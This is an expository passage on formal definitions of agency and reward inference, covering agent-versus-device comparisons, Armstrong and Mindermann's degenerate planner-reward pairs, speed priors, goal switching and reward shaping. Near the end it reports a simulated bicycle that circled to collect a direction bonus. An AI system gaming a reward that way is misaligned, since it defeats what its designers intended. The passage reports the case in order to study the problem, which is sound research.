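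The block-circling goals that turned the circling triangle into an agent were a special case. The limit also fits a theorem by McGregor and colleagues, who prove that any deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some goal and set of beliefs. They also prove the converse, that random behaviour is never the only optimal one. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, over any number of trials, and still has a choice of interpretations.

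#### The penalty for never making a mistake

The term log₂(*T* + 1) means that no goal can give a record of *T* moves a probability above 1/(*T* + 1), because the error rate is unknown for every goal. A universal device class has no such limit, since it includes rules that never err. A thermostat that follows its 24-bit rule without error for 2^24 readings, or about 32 years at one reading a minute, must therefore come out as more likely a device than an agent, whatever goals the agent class contains.

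The same would eventually happen to a perfect chess player. "Find the best move and always play it" is a rule of fixed length, and a long enough faultless record outweighs that length. If the planner and the goal together take 300 bits, this would need about 2^300 moves, so it has no practical importance, but it shows that flawless pursuit of a goal counts against agency in the very long run, which is surely an unintended result.

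This happens because the uniform prior on the error rate gives no weight to a rate of exactly zero. If the observer instead puts half the prior weight on zero, the penalty for a record without errors is at most one bit. The margin for a computable deterministic system then stays between −*b* − 1 and *a*, however much data the observer collects. The margin also converges, because each mixture approaches the total weight of its hypotheses that never fail, apart from the factor for the error rate.

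Both *a* and *b* depend on the reference machine. On a machine where each rewriting takes only 3 bits, for example, the probability of an agent would stay between 6 and 89 per cent for every such system. On other machines, the limits may be too wide to matter much. The invariance theorem restricts how much *a* and *b* can differ between two machines, but it does not determine which machine's values are right.

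#### Random behaviour

Random devices need a separate calculation. Suppose a triangle in an open field moves up with probability 0.5, down with 0.3, left with 0.15 and right with 0.05. At each step, an agent with random errors gives one probability to each optimal action and another to each of the rest. The closest match treats up and down as tied for best and errs on one move in five. It loses an average of 0.074 bits per move relative to the true probabilities, so the device's lead over a list of ordinary goals grows by about 74 bits every thousand moves, without limit.

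A universal class also contains goals with the noise written into them, such as a reward for making exactly the moves on a given list. Listing this triangle's moves in compressed form takes about 1.65 bits per move, the same as a device that knew the true probabilities would need. Hutter notes that a mixture of deterministic programs is as rich as a mixture of random ones, up to a constant factor, and *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* shows that the two constructions define the same class of priors. The agent mixture needs extra bits only to state where the list ends and to account for the unknown error rate. After 100,000 moves, these extra bits total about 40 plus a constant, whereas ordinary goals would be about 7,400 bits behind the device. The device's lead can still grow without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the record's length. The agent class stays this close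 by including a "goal" that merely memorises the noise, which nobody would offer as an explanation.

### Every reward fits every behaviour

So far the agent has planned optimally, apart from random errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) let the way of planning vary too. They ask whether we can use simplicity to infer what a person wants once we know everything about how the person behaves.

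In their setting, a *policy* π assigns one action to each situation, and a *reward* *R* assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of situation and action. A *planner* *p* is any function that turns rewards into policies, so it represents all of a person's rationality and biases. The pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer knows π completely, so the observer can already predict every action and would learn nothing from watching longer.

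Without further assumptions, every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any policy π, some planner outputs π whatever reward it receives. This matters to a helper who wants to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the helper does, there is a possible reward for which its *regret* (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) is at least half the worst regret possible.

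Results of this kind usually disappear once simpler hypotheses get more weight. To show that this one does not, Armstrong and Mindermann build three *degenerate pairs* directly from the policy:

- The planner follows π whatever the reward, and the reward is 0 everywhere. The person has habits and wants nothing.
- The planner greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise. The person wants to do exactly what the person does.
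- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise. The person wants to do anything else and fails every time.

The pair without a goal is effectively a device, though it isn't called one. The greedy pair uses the same reward that is used in the lower limit on the margin.

### Why a sensible language does not help

The length of these pairs depends on the language, and one could design a language that writes the intended pair as the single digit 0 and makes all other pairs very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for combinations of six *basic operations*.

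| Operation | Starting from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | a planner *p* | the pair (*p*, 0) |
| *f*₂ | a reward *R* | the pair of the greedy planner and *R* |
| *f*₃ | a pair (*p*, *R*) | the policy *p*(*R*) |
| *f*₄ | a pair (*p*, *R*) | the pair (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* treats each reward as its negative |
| *f*₅ | a policy π | the planner that always outputs π |
| *f*₆ | a policy π | the reward of 1 for following π and 0 otherwise |

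These operations can turn any compatible pair into each of the three degenerate pairs. *f*₃ applies the planner to the reward to get the policy. Then *f*₅ turns the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and *f*₁ adds the zero reward to give the pair without a goal. Applying *f*₆ and then *f*₂ after *f*₃ instead gives the greedy pair, and *f*₄ turns that into the third pair by reversing the signs of its planner and reward.

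A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these three routes, nor *f*₄ alone, adds more than *c* bits to the shortest description of any pair. In such a language, each degenerate pair is within *c* bits of the simplest pair compatible with the policy (Proposition 7). The proof applies the three routes to the simplest pair. If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits to describe and *c* is 50, no degenerate pair takes more than 10,050.

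By Proposition 8, (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) differ in length by at most *c* bits, because *f*₄ turns each into the other. So a person with certain wants and biases is about as simple to describe as a person with the opposite wants and the opposite way of acting on them.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house that loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. Examining the procedure in Alice's head could show what she wants, if the observer knew what its parts meant. The 2018 definition ignores internal workings, so an observer who uses it cannot draw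 on this evidence.

When a system has only two possible actions, as a thermostat does, the definition cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. Equation 3 treats an error rate of 1 as no less likely than an error rate of 0. The record therefore has the same probability, 1/(*T* + 1), whether the system is rewarded for obeying the thermostat's rule and makes no mistakes, or is rewarded for disobeying it and makes a mistake at every step. The system is an agent in both cases.

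Both propositions hold in every *c*-reasonable language, so choosing a sensible reference machine does not remove the problem. It can even make the problem worse, because a language that is more natural in this sense has a smaller *c*, and the intended pair can then gain less from being simpler than a degenerate one.

### What remains a conjecture

The propositions do not show whether the pair we would consider right is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not, and they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. They also argue, but do not prove, that ordinary programming languages are *c*-reasonable for a small *c*. This is hard to doubt, since picking the action with the highest reward, for instance, takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

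They give three arguments for the conjecture. One is that specifying human irrationality takes a lot of information. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of this bias would have to include its strength for each kind of good and each person.

Another argument is that judgements about rationality involve choices that behaviour does not determine. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choice is rational in some gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair contains information about the person making the judgement as well as the person judged. They also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands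 of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

### Could Occam's razor suffice after all?

Critics have replied that the intended pair may be the simplest way to generate the policy. This is consistent with Proposition 7. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so if the shortest program for the policy runs the intended planner on the intended reward, each degenerate pair is that program with something added. Human biases may be complicated, but human behaviour is too, so the complexity of the biases does not show that the intended pair is longer than the alternatives. A long and unsuccessful search for something also does not show that it is complicated compared with the policy.

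The critics are right that these arguments do not establish the conjecture. The strongest case for it is that a reasonable pair can be used to calculate how far the person falls short of the best choice in every situation, whereas in the degenerate pairs this shortfall is the same everywhere. A program for the intended pair must therefore contain both the person's behaviour and a detailed account of the person's mistakes. That makes it longer than a program for the behaviour alone, unless the mistakes can be read directly from the shortest program for the behaviour. They could be if that program had a planner and a reward as separate parts. Nobody knows whether it does, but it seems unlikely, because evolution and learning shaped the brain without any need to keep the two separate.

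Even if the critics are also right about the shortest program, the intended pair leads each degenerate pair by at most *c* bits. A lead of 20 bits would mean odds of about a million to one, which would satisfy most people. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore go too far when they say that complexity fails to distinguish a reward from its negative, since pairs within *c* bits of each other need not be equally probable. But the lead depends on the language, and no observation could confirm or enlarge it, because the observer already knows the whole policy. If the conjecture is true, the intended pair could instead trail by thousands of bits.

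The critics also object that the same argument would show that simplicity is useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could construct degenerate pairs there too. For example, the initial conditions could be an empty void and the laws could list everything that happens.

Separating a person's planner from their reward resembles separating physical laws from initial conditions, but physicists can vary the initial conditions while the laws stay the same. A "law" that lists the path of one thrown stone doesn't predict the next throw, whereas Newton's laws apply to both. To do the same with a person, one would have to change the reward without changing the planner, and know the new reward. Behaviour alone can't show that these conditions are met, because every observed action comes from the planner and the reward together.

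### Adding assumptions about the planner or the reward

Some methods try to supply the missing knowledge. Because behaviour and simplicity are not enough to infer rewards, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known or can be labelled. A program can then learn how behaviour relates to reward and use this to infer rewards in new cases. This works only if the labels are right and people pursue unlabelled rewards in the same way as labelled ones.

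Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future. If the reward is known, choices can reveal beliefs. For example, if we assume that a player serving in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, we can use the player's choices to estimate what they expect to happen, provided we also place some restrictions on the form of their beliefs.

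One can also assume a planner, as the 2018 definition does, which narrows the possible rewards but usually leaves more than one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the most common assumptions about how people choose, and how far real behaviour can depart from each assumption before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

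Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as a reasonable reward or a mistake, which one cannot learn from behaviour. People routinely agree about what others want, which suggests they share many of these assumptions. A follow-up post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that a simple addition can be enough to pick out a reasonable reward.

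The same remedy could be applied to the agent-or-device label. An observer could exclude rewards for obeying a rule from the agent class and rules that contain a planner from the device class, then use a long record to decide between what is left. But the observer would first have to decide which rewards merely restate a rule and which rules contain a planner, and these are close to the questions the comparison was supposed to answer.

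## Charging for computing time and for long goals

An observer who penalizes every rule for its computing time doesn't have to decide which rules contain a planner. Working out the best action at every step usually takes far longer than reacting to an input, so the penalty is automatically larger for rules that plan. Orseau and colleagues suggest this penalty for the device class because, when only length counts, a device with a built-in planner of *a* bits keeps the agent's lead below *a* bits.

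### The speed prior

A *speed prior* gives a program less weight the longer it runs. The idea comes from Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a version in which a program of ℓ bits that runs for *t* steps has the weight 2^(−ℓ)/*t*. The program's *charge* is minus the base-2 logarithm of this weight:

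charge = ℓ + log₂ *t* bits.

A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time in steps. Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to the score as lengthening the program by one bit, and running for a billion steps (about 2^30) adds about 30 bits. The lowest score of any program that prints a given string is the string's *Levin complexity*, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin.

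In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) justifies the penalty by assuming that a machine with limited resources computed the data. Outputs that no method can compute within *t* steps should then have a total probability of at most about 1/*t*. Filan and colleagues prove that their version also has this property.

Charging for time slightly weakens the guarantee on predictions. The mixture can now lose up to ℓ + log₂ *t* bits relative to a deterministic rule of length ℓ, where *t* is the time needed to produce the whole record and so grows with each reading. If the thermostat's 24-bit rule takes 50 steps per reading, the limit after a million readings is about 50 bits, compared with 24 without the time charge.

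Penalizing computing time makes the mixture computable, though hardly practical. Filan and colleagues give a method that computes their version in doubly exponential time, and they prove that no method can do so in polynomial time. If one could, a program could use it to produce, in polynomial time, a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the mixture gives the lower probability. The mixture would then predict every bit wrongly, which contradicts their earlier proof that it makes only logarithmically many errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time.

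### Free planning for agents

The 2018 proposal penalises only devices for computing time, so the agent class incurs no penalty for solving the planning problem for each goal (the Bellman equation). Orseau and colleagues recognise that everything may then look like an agent.

A short calculation shows when this happens. To keep it simple, suppose that the rule and the goal predict the record equally well, with no errors or ties, so that only their charges differ. A rule of ℓ bits costs ℓ + log₂ *t*. Rewritten as a reward for following the rule, it costs ℓ + *b*, where *b* is the length of the extra code. The goal is cheaper once

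log₂ *t* > *b*.

If *b* is 20 bits, this takes about a million steps. A thermostat that uses 50 steps per reading and takes one reading a minute reaches that total in about 15 days. From then on it counts as an agent whose goal is to follow the thermostat rule, although its behavior has not changed.

This drift appears only if we ignore the agent's penalty of log₂(*T* + 1) bits for a faultless record of *T* readings. The device's penalty for computing time grows at the same rate, so the two cancel, and the rule becomes a goal only if a single reading takes more than about 2^*b* steps. Giving half the prior weight to an error rate of zero removes the agent's penalty and restores the drift.

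To compensate for the free planning, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a goal of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The rewritten rule then costs 2(ℓ + *b*) bits, which is less than ℓ + log₂ *t* only if

log₂ *t* > ℓ + 2*b*.

For the 24-bit thermostat rule, this means 2^64 steps, or about 700 billion years of readings, so the doubled penalty keeps the rule from counting as a goal.

### How complex may a goal be?

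The same penalty applies to real goals. Suppose a system really does pursue a goal of ℓ bits. As an agent it costs 2ℓ. As a device that contains the goal and a planner of *a* bits, it costs ℓ + *a* + log₂ *t*. The agent explanation is cheaper only if

ℓ < *a* + log₂ *t*.

With a 50-bit planner that runs for 2^30 steps, the limit on the goal's length is 80 bits. A system with a 30-bit goal is therefore classed as an agent by a margin of 50 bits, and one with a 200-bit goal as a device by a margin of 120 bits.

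Eighty bits is about ten characters of ordinary text. In a maze of 256 cells, naming one cell takes 8 bits, so the goal of visiting five particular cells in order takes 40 bits and the goal of visiting fifteen takes 120, plus a few bits for the instruction itself. A triangle that takes the shortest route between its targets is an agent by about 40 bits in the first case and a device by about 40 bits in the second, although it plans equally well in both. In the second case, the observer would call the triangle a device but would still predict its next move from the list of cells and a calculation of shortest routes.

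Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of 2 in the exponent only as an example. If *k* replaces it, so that the weight is 2^(−*k*ℓ), the limit on real goals becomes (*a* + log₂ *t*)/(*k* − 1), and a rewritten rule counts as an agent once log₂ *t* exceeds (*k* − 1)ℓ + *kb*. The table uses the same figures as before.

| Factor *k* on the goal's length | Longest goal that still makes an agent | Running time at which the thermostat rule becomes an agent |
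|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 2^20 steps |
| 1.1 | 800 bits | about 2^24 steps |
| 1.5 | 160 bits | 2^42 steps |
| 2 | 80 bits | 2^64 steps |
| 3 | 40 bits | 2^108 steps |

Any factor above 1 limits how complex a goal may be. A larger factor protects better against disguised rules but lowers that limit.

One can fairly object that the penalty is ad hoc, since no argument leads to this particular form. It also applies to real goals as well as spurious ones, so it can favour devices for the wrong reason, as the 80-bit limit shows.

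Penalizing goals by length still has some merit. A rule rewritten as a goal contains the whole rule, so it is usually long, whereas the goals that make it worthwhile to explain behavior by what a system wants are usually short. The doubled penalty adds another ten million bits for "Do whatever these ten million bits of network weights prescribe", but only 2 more for "Reach the magenta balloon", which takes 2 bits to pick from a list of four goals.

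Adding a flat penalty of 40 bits to every goal, whatever its length, would avoid the limit. The system with the 50-bit planner would be classified as an agent by a margin of 40 bits even if its goal were very complex, and the thermostat rule would remain a device for 2^60 steps. But this penalty is equivalent to starting with odds of about a trillion to one against agents. It would reverse every agent verdict with a margin below 40 bits, including the one for the straight run to the magenta balloon.

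### Two versions of the speed prior

The factor 2 looks less arbitrary beside Schmidhuber's original prior, in which program length also counts twice. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* builds that prior from a search procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase *i*, each program of ℓ bits gets 2^(*i* − ℓ) steps, so one that needs *t* steps first finishes when *i* is about ℓ + log₂ *t*. The prior multiplies the phase's weight, 2^(−*i*), by the program's weight within the phase, 2^(−ℓ), so length counts once in each. Filan and colleagues prove that the result is 2^(−2ℓ)/*t*, up to a constant factor.

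With this prior, the penalty is 2(ℓ + *a*) + log₂ *t* bits for a device that plans and 2ℓ bits for a goal whose penalty is doubled. The goal's penalty is smaller by 2*a* + log₂ *t*, or 130 bits in the example, however long the goal is, so the 80-bit limit disappears.

However, the problem of disguised rules partly returns. A rule rewritten as a goal now takes fewer bits than the plain rule once log₂ *t* exceeds 2*b*, which is 40 bits here. The thermostat still needs about 42,000 years to reach this threshold, but a neural network needs much less time. If Maia-3, the network that imitates human chess players, used each of its 79 million parameters once per move, it would pass 2^40 steps after about 14,000 moves. It would then count as an agent whose goal is to do what its weights prescribe.

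Orseau and colleagues cite both versions without choosing between them. Their correction limits how complex a goal may be under one version, but under the other it sets no such limit and gives less protection against disguised rules.

### Charging both sides

It is hard to justify exempting the agent class from the time charge for planning. If the charge reflects the computing time needed to produce the behaviour, as in Schmidhuber's argument, then it should include planning, because an agent that plans has to do that computation. If it reflects the time needed to predict the behaviour, planning should still count, because the observer has to work out the optimal actions before using a goal to predict anything.

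If it does, and the doubled penalty is dropped, a system with a real goal takes ℓ + log₂ *t* bits as an agent and ℓ + *a* + log₂ *t* bits as a device with a planner. The log₂ *t* terms cancel, so the system counts as an agent by a margin of *a* bits, whatever the length of its goal. A system that follows a plain rule takes ℓ + log₂ *t* bits as a device and about *b* bits more when the rule is written as a goal, provided the planner spends no time looking ahead when the reward depends only on the current move. That system therefore counts as a device by about *b* bits, and increasing the running time no longer makes it an agent.

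This again limits the agent's lead to *a*, the limit that the speed prior was supposed to loosen. That seems a minor drawback. A lead of 50 bits already means odds of about 10^15 to 1, and the speed prior with free planning only raised the limit to 80 bits in the example. That limit grows by another bit each time the record doubles, but the growth comes from the time charge, not from new evidence about goals.

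#### A network that never searches

For a trained network such as AlphaGo's policy network, the result depends on how steeply the charge rises with time. Suppose its weights take 10 million bits and it needs 10 million steps per move. Under a logarithmic charge, its running time over a thousand moves adds only 33 bits, so its total as a device is about 10,000,033 bits.

The goal of winning takes few bits to state but an enormous search to apply. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. A program that evaluated each position once, in a thousand steps, and stored the results would need about 2^576 steps. No physical computer could run this search, but a logarithmic charge for computing time adds only 576 bits, a tiny fraction of the length of the weights. The network would therefore count as an agent, but by at most *a* bits, because a device can run the same search. As with Maia-3, the weights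 predict the network's imperfect moves better than the goal does, but they would need millions of moves to make up for their length.

One could instead add the running time itself to the length, not just its logarithm. The search would then add about 2^576 bits, which rules it out, but the network would add 10 million bits for every move. Naming a move on a board of 361 points takes only about 8.5 bits, plus a few steps to print it. A plain list of the moves would therefore have a lower total than either explanation. *Musings on the Speed Prior* makes the general point that a strong enough penalty on time favours a lookup table that memorises everything. The network would count as a device, but the list would not help predict the network's next move.

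A fixed time limit is a more useful compromise. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) describes a standard measure that counts only a program's length but excludes programs that exceed the limit. Orseau and colleagues also mention priors that depend on the observer's computing power and background knowledge. An observer who can run the network but not the exhaustive search can still use "it wants to win" to predict the network's play if they have a strong Go program, and may reasonably call the network an agent. Without such a program, the observer cannot turn the goal into predictions and has to rely on the network's weights. The network's status then depends on what the observer can compute, which suits a relative definition of agency better than a penalty of 576 bits for an impossible search.

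### Running time also depends on the machine

A speed prior prevents very slow programs from counting as simple, but it may not reduce the dependence on the reference machine, because running time also depends on the machine. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) gives the example of checking whether a row of zeros is followed by equally many ones. For an input of length *N*, a Turing machine with one tape needs about *N* log *N* steps, while a machine with two tapes needs about *N*, because it can copy the zeros to the second tape and match them against the ones. For a million symbols, the difference is a factor of about 20, or 4.3 bits.

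Changing the reference machine has only a small effect on the charge if the new machine simulates others efficiently. Lu and Oliveira define a *time-optimal* machine as one that can run any other machine's programs with a constant number of extra bits and a slowdown of at most a constant times log *t*. Moving to such a machine therefore adds at most a constant plus log₂ log₂ *t* to the charge. At 2^30 steps, the second term is about 5 bits. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) states that changing the universal machine causes at most a logarithmic slowdown, but this does not hold for every universal machine.

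With only one tape, the slowdown can be much worse. According to a theorem in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), a one-tape machine can do the work of a machine with several tapes in about the square of the time. Squaring the time doubles its logarithm, so the charge for a program that took 2^30 steps may rise by 30 bits. With a speed prior, the possible change in the charge therefore grows with the running time, instead of staying within a constant as it did under the invariance theorem.

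If only devices are penalized for computing time, a slower reference machine can reverse a verdict. Suppose a system has a 100-bit goal and a 50-bit planner, and the penalty on goals is doubled. On the machine with several tapes, planning takes 2^30 steps, so the limit on goals is 80 bits and the system is a device by 20 bits. If planning takes 2^60 steps on the one-tape machine and the other lengths stay the same, the device's penalty rises by 30 bits while the goal's penalty is unchanged. The limit is then 110 bits, and the system is an agent by 10 bits. If agents and devices were both penalized for time, the slowdown would cancel in this comparison.

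*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* gives a more optimistic account, describing the prior on a different machine as "not essentially different". In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber argues that predictions from the speed prior remain good if another machine computed the data. This is plausible for predictions, because even squaring the running time only doubles a logarithmic term. But as with Solomonoff's mixture, agreement about the next output does not determine whether to call the system an agent. *The New AI* also recommends machines with several tapes to avoid the quadratic slowdown, so the choice of machine still matters in practice.

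### Time does not separate planners from rewards

Penalizing running time also does not make simplicity a reliable way to infer what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that degenerate explanations are among the simplest when only length counts, and in an appendix they extend the result to two measures that include running time. Both measures add the lengths of the planner and the reward to a time term, which is either the time needed to run the planner on the reward or the logarithm of that time.

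The degenerate pair without a goal runs about as fast as the person's policy, because its planner ignores the reward and just runs that policy. The greedy pair is slower, because its planner compares the rewards of all available actions, and to find each reward it has to run the policy and check whether the action matches. With four actions, it runs the policy four times. This adds only 2 bits under the logarithmic measure, but it would add 3,000 bits under the other measure if the policy takes 1,000 steps.

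Armstrong and Mindermann remove even this extra computing time by letting the planner read the reward's program. Their modified planner checks whether that program has the form "run this policy and return 1 if the action matches". If it does, the planner extracts the policy, runs it once and performs the action it gives. Otherwise it compares the rewards as before. It always chooses the same actions as the greedy planner, but on this reward it takes little longer than the policy alone. The same change works for the planner that minimises a negative reward. They only sketch the proof, and this part of it requires the planner to receive the reward as a program, not just as values.

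They also consider measures that limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward. The pair without a goal has the simplest possible reward, so an extra penalty on complex rewards, such as the doubled penalty on goals, favors it. The other two pairs have very simple planners, so a penalty on complex planners favors them. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But a new pair could still meet this requirement by combining the pair without a goal in some situations with the greedy pair in the rest, because this can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

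## How many of the attributed goals are terminal

An observer who decides that a system is an agent also has to say what its goals are and how many of them are terminal, meaning wanted for their own sake. The assumptions used to count terminal goals can change whether the observer judges the system to be an agent, as they do for the triangle in the maze. The triangle heads for one balloon (magenta in one sentence of the 2018 paper, blue in another), then turns away midway through the maze and goes to the green one.

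Orseau and colleagues give this record an agent score of 30.30 nats, against a device score of 64.49, if an agent may change goals. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent score is 92.14, because many of the moves are mistakes whichever balloon the triangle wants. Two observers who differ only on whether agents can change goals would therefore disagree about the triangle, with one calling it an agent by 49.3 bits and the other calling it a device by 39.9 bits.

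### A prior on changes of goal

Under the *switching prior*, the triangle has a chance of 1/(*t* + 1) of dropping its current goal after step *t*, which is 1/2 after the first step and 1/31 after the thirtieth. If it drops the goal, it draws a new one from the list with equal probabilities, and in the formula as printed it may draw the same one again.

The probability of keeping one goal for all *T* steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (*T* − 1)/*T* = 1/*T*, which is a penalty of 5.9 bits over 60 steps. A single change to a particular balloon after step *s* adds a penalty of log₂(4*s*) bits, or 6.9 bits if it comes after step 30. The two agent scores differ by 89.2 bits, so the gain from better predictions is many times larger than this penalty.

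Switching does not combine well with the exact average over error rates, so Orseau and colleagues averaged over 50 evenly spaced rates from 0 to 1 instead. Because one of these rates is exactly zero, the penalty for not knowing the rate is at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits for a faultless record. Under equation 3, that penalty keeps growing as the record gets longer.

The probability the observer assigns to changes of goal hardly matters unless it is practically zero. If agents that can change goals get half the weight of the agent class, the margin drops by 1 bit. The triangle would count as a device only if their share fell below about 1 in 700 trillion, which corresponds to the break-even shift of 49.3 bits.

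On this reading, the triangle has two goals in succession. But the 2018 definition lets a reward depend on the whole history, so "approach the first balloon, then go to the green one" can also be a single goal, though the list of four balloons doesn't include it. The record alone doesn't show whether the triangle wanted to approach the first balloon for its own sake.

### A key that opens a door

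Suppose a balloon is behind a locked door and the key is elsewhere in the maze. The triangle picks up the key by entering its cell, goes through the door and reaches the balloon, which ends the run. Most people would say that the triangle wants the balloon and that the key is a means to it. The table lists three reward functions the triangle might have. In each, a reward loses a tenth of its value for every step it is delayed.

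| Event | Balloon only | Key payment taken back | Plain bonus for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Each later step with the key | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Reaching the balloon with the key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reaching the balloon without the key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The function in the middle column always produces the same behaviour as "balloon only", even though under it the triangle seems to want the key, to dislike carrying it, and to get nothing from the balloon once it has the key. For example, if the triangle picks up the key on its first step and reaches the balloon on its fourth, its total is 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.729. With "balloon only" it gets the same total, 1 × 0.9³ = 0.729.

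This is an example of *potential-based shaping*, a technique for speeding up learning by rewarding progress. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which must be 0 once the run has ended. For each move from *s* to *s*′, the designer then adds

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward. In the table, Φ is 1 while the triangle holds the key and 0 otherwise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. The proof is short. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the best. Since the argument doesn't depend on the layout of the maze, it also holds with the door open or with a second key. They also proved a converse: apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change can alter the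 optimal policy in some environment.

The ties between actions stay the same too, so equation 3 gives every record the same probability under both functions. The posterior odds between them therefore always equal the prior odds, whatever the triangle does and wherever it is.

Shaping can add many apparent goals at once. In a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which a learner must pick up four numbered flags in order before it reaches its goal. The shaped reward gives it credit for each flag. Someone who counted the events that earn credit would find five goals, although the optimal behaviour is the same as if only the final goal earned credit.

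*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a complete list of someone's preferences between gambles over whole histories would leave this kind of shaping undetermined, as long as every starting state has the same potential. The two reward functions rank all possible histories of the triangle identically, so it seems better to regard them as two ways of writing down the same wants than as two hypotheses about the triangle. The formalism identifies terminal goals by which events the reward function rewards, and this method fails if both functions describe the same wants.

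Two kinds of evidence could still separate the functions. The first is noisy comparisons between fragments of histories, which Skalse and colleagues show determine the reward of every possible move. A record of behaviour contains no such comparisons, because the system would have to report, for example, how much it likes picking up the key with nothing afterwards. The second is the behaviour of systems that plan only a few steps ahead. A triangle that looks three steps ahead and wants only the balloon has no preference between its moves while the balloon is far away, but with the shaped reward it goes for any key within three steps. An observer could use this difference only if they knew how far ahead the triangle plans. Otherwise they could explain the same moves with a different planner, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs.

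### A bonus that the triangle keeps

By contrast, a reward that the system never has to give back can change what the system does. Klassen's lecture gives the example of a bicycle that learns to ride to a goal. If it earns a bonus for riding in the right direction and loses nothing for riding back, it does best by circling and collecting the bonus on every lap. In 1998, a simulated bicycle did this, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

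The plain bonus in the table is safer, because the triangle can pick up the key only once. While the door is locked, the bonus doesn't change the optimal moves, since a triangle that wants only the balloon has to fetch the key anyway. Both functions therefore give each record the same probability. If "balloon only" starts with a lead of 40 bits because its program is shorter, it still leads by 40 bits after a million runs. In a language where the bonus takes fewer bits to describe, the lead would be smaller, but more runs still wouldn't change it.

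In the general pattern that Skalse and colleagues describe, optimal behaviour barely constrains the rewards in places the system never visits, except that going there must not be more attractive than what it does. It doesn't constrain the rewards for impossible moves. In the locked maze, the triangle can't go through the door without the key, so an observer can assign any reward to doing so without contradicting any record. If someone then leaves the door open, the inferred reward may predict any behaviour.

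Mistakes can reveal more than perfect behaviour does. Suppose the triangle is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it makes a mistake less often the more reward the mistake loses. If the key brings a bonus of its own, a wasted step on the way to it loses more reward, so the triangle errs less often there. An observer who knows how strongly the frequency of mistakes depends on the lost reward can then detect the bonus even when the door is locked. According to Skalse and colleagues, such behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. The 2018 formula can't use this evidence, because its agents make all mistakes equally often.

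### What a diagnostic situation is worth

In a *diagnostic situation*, two goal hypotheses predict different actions. Suppose somebody opens the door, and the triangle is in a corridor with the balloon 10 steps to its right and the key 4 steps to its left. If the triangle goes straight to the balloon, it arrives on the tenth step, which is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.39. If it fetches the key first, it picks up the key on the fourth step, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.73 times the bonus, and reaches the balloon on the 18th, which is worth 0.9¹⁷ = 0.17. The detour is worthwhile if the bonus is above 0.30, so a triangle with the bonus of 0.5 should go left, and one that wants only the balloon should go right.

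The observer could not detect a bonus of 0.2 here, since the triangle would go right with or without it. To detect a bonus that small, the observer has to shorten the detour. With the key one step to the left, the triangle goes for the key if the bonus is above 0.07.

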